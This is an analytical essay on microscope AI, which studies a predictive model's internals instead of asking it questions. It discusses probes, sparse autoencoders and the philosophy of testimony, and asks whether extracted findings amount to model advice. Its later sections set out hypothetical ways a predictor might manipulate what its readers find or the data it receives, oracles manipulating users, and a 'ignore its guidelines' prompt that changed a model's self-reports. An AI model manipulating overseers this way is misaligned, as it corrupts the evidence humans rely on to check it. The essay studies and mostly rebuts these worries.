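# Whether knowledge extracted from a model's internals is still the model's advice

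## What it means to learn from a model without asking it anything

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting knowledge out of a powerful machine-learning model without using its answers or letting it act. Developers train the model to predict some body of data. Researchers then study the model's internals to learn about the part of the world the data came from. The idea is part of AI safety research, where it appeals because a model that gives no answers and takes no actions should have fewer ways to do harm.

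The usual point of comparison is an oracle, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) notes that an oracle can influence the world only through its user, but Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, expect most oracles to have a motive to manipulate users through the content of their answers.

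People who use a model as a microscope study its internals and read no answers from it, which would seem to remove its means of advising them. The objection is that they still learn from the model, partly in terms it supplied, and then act on what they learned, which looks much like taking its advice. Judging that objection requires some understanding of what a trained network contains and how people examine it.

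### What training leaves behind

A neural network is a series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. During training, a program compares the network's predictions with the correct ones across many examples, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This training gives the numbers in the middle ("hidden") layers whatever arrangement helps the last layer predict, without anyone specifying what they should stand for. A representation is a pattern of numbers inside the network that encodes something about its input.

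*Visualizing Representations* (Olah, 2015) shows the effect on a small scale with handwritten digits. Each image enters the network as 784 numbers. In those raw numbers, images of different digits are mixed together. After one hidden layer of a network that has learned to tell the digits apart, the images form much more distinct groups.

Language gives a richer case. A network for a language task can begin with every word on its own axis, in a space with as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, and squeeze that space down to a couple of hundred dimensions. Words that turn up in similar surroundings call for similar predictions, so they end up near one another: cities by cities, body parts by body parts. Directions in the space carry meaning as well. Writing v(w) for the list of numbers the network assigns to the word w,

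v(woman) − v(man) ≈ v(queen) − v(king)

The system learned gender without a programmer putting it there, because text uses words differently around "man" and "woman", and encoding the difference helps a network predict text. Microscope AI relies on the more general tendency of a network that predicts something well to encode regularities in it, possibly including some that nobody has noticed yet.

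### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Olah flattened the hundreds of dimensions onto a page, keeping close neighbours close, and looked at the result. Researchers now have more targeted tools, two of which come up very often.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one chosen property from a model's representations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model encodes the tense of a sentence. The researcher runs sentences with known tenses through the model, records the representation h of each, and trains the probe to predict the tense from h alone. The simplest kind of probe computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, and classifies the sentence as past tense if the result is above zero. If the probe classifies new sentences accurately, the weights w mark a direction in the model's internal space that correlates with tense.

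*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to work out the computations inside neural networks, describes two limits of probes of this kind. First, someone has to define the property well enough to label examples, so the probe finds only concepts that people were already looking for. Second, a successful probe shows only a correlation, so the model may carry information about tense without ever using it.

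A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the other end, with no list of concepts. The difficulty it addresses is that single units in a network usually respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, which the field calls superposition, is that a network can store more features than it has dimensions provided that each feature is active only rarely. An SAE is a second, smaller-depth network that tries to undo the packing. Its encoder turns the hidden numbers h into a much longer list f, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from f. In a common version, training minimises

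‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|

where ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second punishes having many entries of f switched on at once, and λ sets how much that matters. What comes out is a large dictionary of features, few of them active on any given input. A person, or another model, then looks at the inputs that switch a feature on and gives it a name.

An SAE's reconstruction of a model's hidden numbers loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which researchers replaced hidden numbers in GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

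Both tools produce only numbers, from which people have to infer an extracted finding, meaning a claim about the world based on a model's internals. They first infer a description of the model from the numbers ("this feature responds to legal language"), then use that description to infer something about the model's subject matter ("so these documents share a legal origin"). The review treats descriptions of components as hypotheses, criticizes researchers for often mistaking them for conclusions, and proposes testing whether a description predicts how the network behaves. This is a good test of the first step, but a description could pass it even if the network is wrong about the world.

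### From the telescope to the microscope

The idea of looking through a network, as well as at it, goes back to a 2015 essay in which Olah compares visualising representations to using a telescope. Watching how a telescope magnifies the sky teaches us something about the telescope, but the remarkable part is what we learn about the stars. Olah argues that we can likewise learn as much about the data from representations as about the network, and perhaps more.

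The essay's best example is a map of Wikipedia. Researchers at Google had trained a network to predict which words occur in a passage, and the training also produced a list of numbers for each English article. When plotted, a large fraction of the articles fell into a few regions: sports, music, films, species and science. The sports region was bigger than Olah had expected, probably because athletes, teams, stadiums, seasons and tournaments each tend to get their own articles. The map revealed something about Wikipedia that anyone could confirm by counting articles.

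The less-quoted second half of the comparison is that an observer stops noticing a good telescope but does notice a scratch on its lens. Olah thinks most of what representations teach about networks comes from such oddities, or from comparing one representation with another. In the essay's example, Olah examined a network that translated English into French, at the point when it had read the whole English sentence and was about to produce French. The sentences were grouped mostly by their first word, rather than by meaning as one might hope. Olah's suggested explanations concern the network. It was about to choose the first French word, so it may have needed that information most, or the first word may be the hardest to translate. Someone who took the pattern for a discovery about English would have been studying a quirk of the network instead.

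Four years later the comparison became a proposal about safety. Hubinger (2019) set out Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, after long exchanges between the two. Hubinger warned that the account was an interpretation, though Olah replied that it was pretty accurate. At the time, Olah led Clarity, an OpenAI team that worked on understanding networks. The post lists four ways such understanding might make AI safer, in Olah's order of importance, and the last is "building microscopes not agents".

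An agent here is a system that chooses and takes actions in the world. Olah complained that people worried about dangerous agents had nonetheless accepted that someone must build them, because agents seem likely to outcompete everything else. Olah mostly shared that expectation and doubted that microscopes could compete, but thought nothing compels anyone to build agents. Developers could train a predictive model on a large amount of data, inspect it to see what it had learned, and use the insights to inform whatever they wanted to do. The post leaves open whether a person or an automated process would act on the insights.

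Olah used Google Translate to illustrate the difference between a microscope and an oracle. A person who types in a sentence and copies out the translation is using the system as a tool or oracle, and its value lies in the output. A microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system. The post offers the contrast only as an analogy and presents no such interface, but one might show which distinctions the system draws between near-synonyms, or which features of an English sentence govern the form of a French verb. A person using it might learn more French and then translate the sentence unaided.

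Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reduced the idea to a procedure with two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on the data one wants to understand, and use tools for inspecting networks to verify that the model is not performing any optimization.
2. Use the same kind of tools to understand what the model learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

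"Optimization" here means a search inside the model for whatever scores best on some objective. On this view, a model that only predicts has no goal for its readers to worry about. If the tools detect a search, the developers halt. Hubinger regards it as an open question whether modelling and optimization can be separated cleanly enough for this check to work. The 2020 definition of microscope AI nevertheless includes the check, so it covers both a way of reading a model and a condition on what kind of model it may be.

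By 2025, at least one prominent use of the term no longer included the condition. Sharkey and colleagues describe microscope AI as training a network to model a data set, then using interpretability techniques to gain insight into the predictors it has found, some of them possibly new. They are interested in this as a method of scientific discovery. They argue that ordinary statistical methods rely on human assumptions, typically assume linear relationships, and cannot handle massive data of mixed kinds, whereas networks can. They count several existing studies as versions of the idea. In these studies, researchers extracted chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, used a network trained on mugshots and judges' decisions to find out how defendants' faces affect rulings, and analysed an image network to learn which visible features of immune cells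 predict the proteins they express.

Another of the review's examples fits Hubinger's proposal less well. Researchers used a language model to turn psychology articles into a graph of causes and effects, then generated hypotheses from the graph. That seems to rely on what the model produced when asked, which is how one uses an oracle. The term "microscope" is now used more loosely than in the proposal, so an argument about the safety of microscopes in Hubinger's sense does not automatically apply to everything now called one.

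### What the objection claims

"It is still the model's advice" combines three complaints, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the others. Model advice here means content that a model selects and presents, and that someone then acts on.

One claim in the objection is that a finding extracted from a model has the same epistemic standing as an answer from it. The review lists protein folding among the problems that networks solve and people cannot. Suppose one biologist asks a model what makes a certain protein fold as it does, and believes the reply. A colleague finds a feature inside the same model that tracks some property of the protein's chain, and concludes that this property drives the folding. According to the objection, both now believe something because a model came to encode it, and neither can yet tell whether the model is right. If training left the model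 mistaken, both biologists are mistaken too.

Another objection is that a model's concepts can steer the people who study it even when every individual finding is true, much as an adviser can influence a decision without lying by choosing which considerations to present. Every model, tool and person divides the world into some set of concepts, an ontology, and whoever studies a network's internals sees the data as that network has divided it. For example, when Olah searched word vectors trained on Wikipedia, the words furthest in the masculine direction were military, leadership and sporting terms, while those furthest in the feminine direction concerned reproduction, romance, healthcare and entertainment. Olah adds that the lists depend on the texts, the model and the quality of the training, and presumes that nineteenth-century literature would give very different ones. The problem could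 get harder with stronger systems. In a 2019 post, Hubinger reports Olah's guess that networks form clearer and more recognisable concepts as they improve, up to roughly human-level performance, and then move towards concepts that are still crisp but "quite alien".

The remaining claim is that once people act on a finding, the model is an input to their decision. Hubinger is open about this in his 2020 overview, where the purpose of the second step is to guide human decisions. If the model had encoded something else, its readers would have found something else and made some different choices. An oracle influences the world through its user in the same way. The model would have this influence even if it had no goals, contained no errors and framed nothing oddly. The overview also suggests that the influence would matter most in high-level, big-picture decisions, such as running a company or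 doing AI research. Hubinger thinks microscope AI has its best chance there, because such decisions are few enough that keeping a human in the loop adds little burden.

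## Philosophical argument: being told something and reading it off

A defender of microscope AI could reply that, in the story of the two biologists, the one who looked inside the model wasn't told anything, but read a result off it as a nurse reads a temperature off a thermometer. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for belief gained because someone said so. Many of them hold that it differs in kind from an instrument reading, which is belief gained from a device whose state reliably varies with the thing measured. If an oracle provides testimony and a microscope provides only readings, the two biologists' beliefs are supported in different ways, even if both beliefs are false.

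### Spots, bells and photographs

The usual starting point is *Meaning* (Grice, 1957), which distinguishes natural from non-natural meaning. Spots on the skin can naturally mean measles. If they do, the patient has measles, and nobody meant anything by the spots. Three rings on the bell of a bus can non-naturally mean that the bus is full. The conductor means something by the rings, and they still mean that the bus is full if the conductor has made a mistake.

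For Grice, a person means something non-naturally by an act when they intend it to produce a belief partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. If someone leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene so that a detective will suspect him, the handkerchief does not mean that the man is guilty in the way a remark could. For that, the detective would at least have to recognise the intention. The recognition must also help produce the belief. A husband who is shown a photograph of his wife behaving too familiarly with another man will become suspicious whatever the motive of the person showing it, and would do so if he found it lying about. With a drawing of the same scene, it matters whether he thinks the artist meant to inform him or was just doodling. Hopkins, in *Factive Pictorial Experience*, similarly describes handmade pictures as informing people somewhat as a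 reliable witness does, and photographs somewhat as seeing does.

An extracted finding looks more like the photograph. A model that has only learned to predict text presumably does not intend to inform whoever later trains a probe on it, and the probe works the same whether or not the researcher believes the model has that intention.

This helps the defender less than it seems to. Natural meaning guarantees truth only because of how Grice defines it. If the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots never meant measles. A researcher looking at a feature cannot tell from the feature alone whether it means something about proteins or only appears to. The planted handkerchief raises a further difficulty, because someone chose it for its effect on the detective without telling the detective anything. Someone may likewise have arranged what the researcher would find.

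### What a speaker adds

Philosophers also disagree about what justifies a belief gained from testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists, among the main questions in the field, whether the justification comes from evidence or from something else, such as the speaker's assurance.

*Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020) discusses Ernest Sosa's evidential view of testimony. Sosa counts knowledge from testimony as a form of knowledge from instruments, since speakers and devices both show regularities that track the truth. Freiman and Miller reply that people say many false things, so if listeners gained knowledge only because testimony is generally reliable, they would gain none.

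Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that telling gives a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. The speaker freely takes responsibility for the truth of what they say, and this gives the listener a reason to believe it. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, similarly distinguishes inviting people's trust from influencing the evidence available to them. Peter Graham gives an example in his review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A host who heads for the fridge, plainly wanting another beer, gives the guests evidence that there is beer in it. If the host instead tells them there is beer in the fridge, they can also complain to the host if there is none.

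On the evidential view, people's words matter only as signs of what they believe. One of Moran's objections is that words would then be poor signs, because people can lie, and listeners would do better to skip speech and read beliefs straight from the mind. Microscope AI is a proposal to do something quite similar with machines.

Someone who learns by telepathy what another person believes still needs a reason to think the belief is true. Graham adds that people often have no better way to find out what someone believes than to ask, because other behaviour reveals so little. Researchers who study networks have a similar difficulty for now, because a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction loses so much information.

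Moran also thinks that evidence such as a footprint or a cigarette end loses its value once an observer learns that someone left it there on purpose. Graham disagrees, since people can also lay out evidence to help. Someone who believes that God arranged the evidence for the laws of nature so that people could understand them has no reason to distrust it. Graham seems right, because deliberate arrangement is a problem mainly when whoever arranged the evidence would have left the same evidence even if the facts had been different.

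### One fever, two ways of finding out

Suppose a patient tells a nurse, "I have a fever", and a thermometer in the patient's mouth shows 39.2 °C. The nurse could form the same belief from either. In Grice's terms, the patient's words have non-natural meaning, so they mean that the patient has a fever even if the patient does not. The thermometer reading has natural meaning, so it means that the patient has a fever only if this is true. If the patient has just drunk hot tea, the reading may mean only that the tea warmed the patient's mouth.

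The remark and the reading can go wrong in different ways. The patient can lie, misjudge, or say "fever" for any feeling of being hot. The thermometer can break, or the nurse can put it in the wrong place. On Moran's account, a patient who lies has broken an assurance, and the nurse can complain to the patient. If a faulty thermometer misleads the nurse, the nurse can complain only to other people, such as the manufacturer or the colleague who should have tested it.

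Those other people helped establish trust in the thermometer. Freiman and Miller summarise the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of the instrument. Thermometers that worked on different principles gave the same readings at 0 and 100 degrees but different readings in the same lukewarm bath, and nobody had a thermometer known to be correct to check them against. Scientists used theories about what might cause the differences to adjust the instruments until their readings matched as closely as possible. They then used the ones they thought best as the standard for the next generation, and repeated the process. A nurse who reads a thermometer today relies on those judgments, even though nobody has told the nurse the patient's temperature.

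Words can serve as readings, too. The nurse might infer a fever from the patient's shaking voice, without taking the patient's word for anything. Conversely, a patient who wants a day off work might press the thermometer against a hot-water bottle while the nurse is out of the room. The patient tells no lie and the thermometer works, but the patient has still decided what the nurse will believe. Using an instrument does not protect the nurse from this, but taking the temperature again while watching the patient does.

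Comparing a microscope to a thermometer is too generous in one respect. A thermometer measures the patient, whom the nurse wants to know about, but a probe measures a model, and the extracted finding is a claim about something else, such as proteins. A closer parallel would be a nurse who scans the brain of the patient's sister to find out whether the sister thinks the patient has a fever. A perfect scan would reveal her belief even if she would have lied about it, but the belief could still be wrong. Reading a model instead of asking it can therefore remove errors that come from insincerity, but not errors in what the model has learned.

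### Whether an oracle's answer is testimony

The defender's reply also assumes that a person who asks an oracle a question receives testimony, which the standard view in philosophy denies. Elizabeth Fricker, whom Freiman and Miller quote, does not count thermometers or tree rings as testifying, and she calls automated station announcements fake testimony. But she allows that a traveller who learns that an airport announcement came from a machine still has good grounds for believing it.

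In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three assumptions behind the refusal to count machines as testifiers: a testifier must intend to testify, must be assessable as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something people can trust, not merely rely on.

Freiman and Miller had earlier suggested a compromise, which was to call the assertion-like outputs of devices "quasi-testimony". The term lets people discuss such outputs as a source of knowledge without pretending that machines are human. They listed four differences from human testimony: machine assertion was not playful or imaginative, it followed a script for a narrow context, its errors were of a different sort, and it did not come from a being with moral worth. Chatbots have since made the points about play and context out of date. Freiman's later article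 mentions ChatGPT writing love songs and analysing political events. Progress in chatbots does not affect the point about moral worth, which does not depend on what a machine can do.

Freiman went on to propose a category called AI-testimony, with three conditions. The output must have propositional content, meaning it states that something is the case. No other human may be directly involved in generating and delivering it. And it must strike the recipient as similar to what a person would produce. An oracle's answer meets all three conditions. A list of active features in a sparse autoencoder does not, since it states nothing until someone interprets it. The defender can point to this difference, but it is shallow, because a program could automatically turn the features into fluent English sentences, and its output could meet every condition without any change in where the content came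 from.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that machines cannot give testimony because they cannot bear responsibility for what they do. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting a claim is an action that commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and acting in line with it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no idea of leaving, has not grasped the claim well enough to mean it. Without responsibility, Sparrow and Flenady argue, machines cannot make assertions at all. This leaves a testimony gap, which a person has to fill by vouching for the machine's output. The person need not fully understand how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has observed over time that it is reliable.

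In Brandom's example, a parrot squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot understands nothing and commits itself to nothing, so it makes no assertion. A listener can still infer that something red is nearby, because the squawk reliably accompanies red things. Brandom says that the parrot works at most as a measuring instrument, and Sparrow and Flenady view AI outputs the same way.

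Defenders of microscope AI face a problem if a model cannot testify, because an oracle's answers are then instrument readings too. One biologist reads the model's output and the other reads its hidden layers, but both rely on a correlation between a state of the machine and the behaviour of proteins. So the arguments that separate machines most sharply from people also make a model's answers more like the findings extracted from its internals.

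If a model can testify, asking it and reading its internals differ in kind, but the difference may not be very reassuring. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) discusses Billy Wheeler's proposal that a testifier is something able to deceive or to withhold information depending on the situation. On that criterion, the machines that can testify are precisely those whose answers people have most reason to doubt. Reading such a machine might well be safer than asking it, but the fact that a reading is not testimony would not make it safer.

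Sparrow and Flenady's argument does bring out one practical difference. Every extracted finding has a researcher who inferred it and can answer for it, whereas a user can pass on an oracle's answer that nobody has vouched for. Sparrow and Flenady note that "the machine said so" excuses the person who says it but doesn't justify the claim. "The feature was there" is no better, unless the researcher can also give reasons to think the feature tracks something real.

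### When a reading deserves belief

For Iizuka, the distinction between a testifier and an instrument depends on how a person treats the system. Someone who asks ChatGPT who the 39th US president was, and simply believes the answer "Jimmy Carter", regards the system as a testifier. Someone who interprets an output before believing anything regards it as an instrument, as people do when a clock shows six seconds past 1:55 and they conclude that it is about two. On this view, both oracles and microscopes can fall into either category. A cautious user can treat an oracle's answer as a clue to what its training texts contained, while a careless researcher can take a feature's label at face value, even though another model may have written it.

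Iizuka also uses a simple calculation to show how a reader's judgment can compensate for an unreliable source. Let a be the probability that a claim from the source is true, and b the probability that the reader judges a claim correctly, by believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The reader then believes a true claim with probability ab, and a false one with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The probability that a claim is true, given that the reader believes it, is

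P(true | believed) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a source is right 60% of the time and a reader judges correctly 90% of the time, the share of accepted claims that are true is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%. Iizuka cautions that people's ability to spot human falsehoods may not carry over to machines.

The same formula applies to extracted findings. If a reader can only guess, b = 0.5 and the result is just a, the reliability of the source. This is a difficulty for the most interesting findings, the ones no human yet knows, because their readers are likely to have a b near 0.5 unless they can test the claim in some other way.

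How a reading came about also matters. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, studies when a language model's statements about itself count as evidence. One requirement, taken from the philosophy of testimony, is that the state a report describes must have helped produce the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining has the same content as the original remark, but a listener learns nothing from it about today's weather. The natural test is whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the question had stayed the same.

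Šekrst examined small models whose developers had published the stages of their training, including a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in the first stage's training text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues from a later stage. When the prompt asked only whether the finished model was conscious, 23 of 25 sampled replies denied it. When the prompt also told the model to ignore its guidelines, 19 of 25 replies affirmed it. Šekrst concludes that the denials are no better evidence than the affirmations. These results come from small models and may not hold for large ones, but the standard Šekrst proposes does not depend on size.

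That standard sets three necessary conditions for a self-report. It has to stay the same when the same question is framed differently, and its "I" has to refer to the system producing it. It also needs a suitable origin, which means that either no stage of training installed its wording as the default reply, or researchers identify an internal state independently of the report, change that state while keeping the prompt fixed, and find that the report changes with it.

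Some researchers have built a direction in a model's internal space by subtracting its representations of answers that deny consciousness from those of answers that affirm it. Pushing the model along that direction changes what it reports, but Šekrst argues that the direction captures only the tendency to give one kind of answer. The same problem arises when someone trains a probe on a model's own answers and then treats the probe as an independent view of what the model knows.

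Šekrst applies the causal requirement to self-reports, but it is just as reasonable for claims about the world. A feature is evidence about proteins only if facts about proteins helped shape it through the training data. Olah's lists of masculine and feminine words are therefore good evidence about how people write on Wikipedia, but much weaker evidence about men and women. The answers of an oracle with the same training would have the same weakness.

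Developers also commonly adjust a chatbot to give answers that human raters prefer, and Šekrst points out that the raters see only text, not the model's internal states. The predictive model in Hubinger's proposal would not go through this stage, which is an advantage. But the advantage comes from how the model is trained, not from reading its internals. A purely predictive model's answers would share it, and findings from inside an adjusted chatbot might not, because the adjustment changes the same weights that produce the chatbot's representations.

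A different debate concerns what people may do with a reading. In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn imagine a system called AlphaPot that has learned from scans of ancient pottery to reconstruct broken pots. It does well on pots whose original shape is known. Archaeologists then use it on a pot whose missing pieces were never recovered, and it generates a plausible shape. If this shape is only a hypothesis, the archaeologists need to look for evidence that the pot had it, but if the shape is evidence, they can already use it to support other claims, such as that two communities traded.

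Khosrowi and Finn argue that the reconstruction is at least evidence that the scans contain evidence, which the philosopher Wendy Parker calls higher-order evidence. They suggest more tentatively that such a system could produce new evidence, because it may detect patterns that human experts cannot.

AlphaPot's reconstruction is an output, so a machine's answer can be some kind of evidence without being testimony. An extracted finding could still be more useful than the answer. The reconstruction is evidence that something in a very large set of scans supports a certain shape, but it doesn't identify what that something is. If researchers found a feature inside AlphaPot that tracked the angle of the handles, archaeologists would know what to measure and could study the handles without the model.

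### Four questions to ask of an answer or a finding

Four questions help in judging how far to trust a belief: who selected the content, whether its effect on the reader influenced the selection, whether anyone can check it independently, and whether the decision would have been different without it. Knowing whether the belief counts as testimony or as a reading helps much less.

How much the researcher decides what to look for depends on the tool. A researcher who trains a probe decides in advance, like a nurse with a thermometer, whereas a patient describing symptoms chooses which ones to mention. With a sparse autoencoder, the model's ontology largely determines which features the researcher can pick from, so in this respect the finding is closer to an oracle's answer than a probe's finding is.

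Content that came from a model may still have been formed without regard to its reader. When a network learns only to predict, readers' reactions don't affect which features it acquires. Raters' reactions do affect the training of many chatbots, even if nobody intends to mislead anyone. The worrying case is consequence modelling, in which a system uses predictions of what its output will cause to choose that output. Such a system might conceivably influence what people find inside it, as the patient influenced the thermometer.

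An independent check is a test whose result does not depend on the model that suggested the claim. Counting Wikipedia's sports articles is an independent check on Olah's map, but asking the same model again or training a second probe on the same layer is not. An oracle's claims are not necessarily harder to check independently than claims read off a model's internals. A laboratory can test a claim about a protein equally well whether it came from an answer or from a feature, and a mathematician can go through an oracle's proof line by line.

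Finally, the nurse gives the patient medicine only because the thermometer reads 39.2 °C, yet nobody would say that the nurse took the thermometer's advice. Any evidence worth having changes some decisions, so influencing a decision is not enough to make a finding advice. That influence does determine how much harm a false or manipulative finding could do, and it can remain even after the finding is confirmed. A laboratory that confirms a claim about a protein no longer needs the model as a reason to believe the claim, but it chose that experiment over another because of what the model had encoded.

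## Theory: can a model shape what its readers will find?

A patient might warm a thermometer on a hot-water bottle to make the nurse think he has a fever. If a model could not similarly act to influence what people conclude from studying its internals, those people would have an assurance that people who take advice usually lack. Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety, treated this as the important safety feature of microscope AI in a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

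Byrnes uses "oracle" for any system that helps people answer questions, whatever its interface, so a microscope counts as one. Byrnes considers a microscope safe if it does no consequence modelling, not merely because nobody asks it questions. A system that does not use predictions about its output's effects cannot choose an output for its effect on a reader, and Byrnes thinks this automatically rules out manipulation and deceit.

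In symbols, a system that models consequences picks the output o with the highest value of

Σ P(w | o) · U(w)

where the sum runs over the ways w that the world might turn out, including what the reader comes to believe, and U scores each of them by the system's goal. A pure predictor instead uses P(o | c), the probability that o comes next in context c. Nothing in that expression scores what happens after someone reads o.

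Agents need to model the consequences of their actions. A robot vacuum, for example, has to predict what its motor commands will do. Oracles can be built with or without consequence modelling. Byrnes contrasts oracles that lack it with one described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety, which deliberately chooses its answers to bring the user's beliefs closer to reality. That goal is benevolent, but the oracle has to predict how the user would react to each possible answer. If its developers specified the goal slightly wrongly, it would use the same predictions to pursue the wrong thing.

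Hubinger replied that this was exactly what he wanted from "myopia". In the 2020 overview, he describes a myopic model as determining its output by some fixed standard, and a non-myopic model as determining it by the output's consequences. A myopic model can still represent those consequences. For example, a model trained on scientific papers may need to represent how scientists react to surprising results in order to predict what they write next, but it is still myopic if it never uses that information to choose what to show a scientist.

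### Why the interface has to be separate

Byrnes thinks the only way to get a model like this is to build its user interface separately and keep it out of the training objective. If developers trained a model on how satisfied biologists were with diagrams of its internals, training would strengthen whatever produced satisfying diagrams, accurate or not. If the developers instead train the model only to predict protein data, and the biologists build a diagram tool afterwards, the biologists' opinions of the diagrams have no effect on the model's training.

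Byrnes's *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019) sets out the wider idea. In self-supervised learning, a program hides part of the data and trains a model to predict it from the rest. This produces more or less a bare model of the world, whose output predictions are incidental to its intended use. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, developers reward a system for what its outputs achieve, so they train the world-model and the output channel together.

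This argument does not by itself favour microscopes over oracles. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* proposes an oracle. Its developers fix the training data and their order in advance, freeze the model after training, and ask only questions about worlds without advanced AI, such as how someone in such a world might design a better solar cell. Byrnes preferred a wrapper around the model's ordinary predictions to a new interface into its internals, and only later called interpretability tools as good an interface as any. A microscope makes the separation easier to keep because its tools come from outside by default. Developers of a question-answering system, by contrast, have a commercial reason to train it on users' reactions.

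Separation during training may not be enough. Byrnes half-jokingly described burying the computer in an underground bunker, training the model under encryption, cutting the power, and then digging up the machine to inspect what the model had learned. Even then, an ambitious misaligned system might have left manipulative traps on the hard drive. Another commenter suggested telling the model nothing about the universe. Byrnes thought that might be safer but would make the model much less useful, since it would not learn what causes Alzheimer's disease.

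### How a predictor might become manipulative

The bunker scenario matters only if training on prediction could produce something that sets traps. Byrnes at first argued that it would not. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, responds only to predictions the model has already made. When the model predicts an item badly, gradient descent changes the weights so that the model would have been more likely to get that item right. Even if the model developed a strategy for making future data easier to predict, later steps would be as likely to discard it as to keep it.

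Byrnes soon became less confident because of interactive environments, in which what a system sees next depends on its earlier outputs or internal states. Developers might create one on purpose, for example by asking a model to name a promising solar-cell material and then training it on papers about that material. They might also create one by accident. In one of Byrnes's examples, which is close to a microscope, a system imagines a series of things, and someone who inspects its internal logs restarts it with different inputs. Reading the internals then gives the system a channel to the outside world.

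Byrnes's example of how this could go wrong uses two minerals, pyrite and hematite. Papers on pyrite tend to be weird nonsense, and papers on hematite tend to be clear. Suppose the model gives pyrite a 60% chance of being the right answer and hematite 40%, and suppose that any particular paper it might see next has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if it is about pyrite and 1 in 100 if it is about hematite, because clear papers are easier to predict. A model that compares complete stories, each with one answer and one paper, gets

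pyrite: 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006
hematite: 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004

and answers "hematite". It has in effect chosen its answer for what the answer will cause it to read.

A commenter with the username interstice pointed out the mistake. If the model answers "pyrite", some paper about pyrite is certain to follow, so the probabilities of all such papers, given that answer, should add up to 1. Adding them up gives back the original 60%. Sampling from a consistent set of probabilities therefore gives no reason to favor hematite. Interstice thought such consistency was not hard to achieve, since even simple networks trained to predict sequences represent a probability distribution. Byrnes accepted the logic but doubted that every future system would follow it. People also get this kind of reasoning wrong. When they learn that a likely cause has an effect they thought unlikely, they may lower their estimate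 of the cause when they should raise their estimate of the effect.

Byrnes's other example was a model that outputs "Help I'm trapped in a GPU!" and then asks for an input of zeros, because zeros would be easy to predict. To this, interstice replied that gradient descent penalises each locally bad prediction. The plea is a poor guess about the next words of a document on European law, so training makes it less likely and doesn't reward it for any easy zeros that come later.

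Calculus makes the point more exact. Let L be the prediction error, θ the weights and x the data. If the model's outputs can affect the data, the full effect of changing the weights is

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂x) · (dx/dθ)

The first term is the change in error on the existing data. The second is the change in error from altering the data, and manipulation would lower error through this term. Ordinary gradient descent on a prediction loss computes only the first term. When developers have fixed the data in advance, the second term is zero anyway.

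Byrnes answered that manipulation might arise even if training doesn't reward it. To predict well, a model has to look for patterns everywhere and work out what kind of longer passage a word belongs to. A capable model that did both might find patterns in its own processing, guess at its situation, and use the expected effects of its output as evidence about what to output. Each of these habits is usually helpful, so training would keep them.

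That is possible, but it shows much less than the original worry seemed to. It explains how errors could lean towards certain outputs, but not why training would build those errors into a consistent plan. Another commenter noted that a system learning only the probability of the next word, given the words before it, gains no information by looking ahead. Byrnes described the argument as brainstorming, and left testing whether language models behave this way as homework. For a microscope whose developers fixed its data in advance, interstice has the stronger argument.

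### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about what happens when the data aren't held fixed. The machine predicts whatever people ask about, people act on its predictions, and the characters come to worry that it may be making self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer in the story points out that the answer to a question isn't really separate from the expected observation. If everyone sells a share because the machine predicts that its price will fall, the prediction is accurate, but a prediction that the price would hold might have been accurate too.

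A fixed point is a prediction p that remains true after people react to it. If f(p) is what happens once the machine has announced p, a fixed point satisfies p = f(p). There may be several fixed points, and accuracy alone does not determine which one the machine will announce.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, offered $100 for a crisp account of how such a machine could go wrong if it had no sense of itself. Maxwell guessed that learning algorithms would go on treating facts about themselves like any other data. The machine might represent a well-known device called the Predict-O-Matic without connecting that device to its own next output. Hubinger disagreed, arguing that training favours simple models, and that a model that has to represent its own prediction process would be simpler if it reused the machinery it already has for making predictions.

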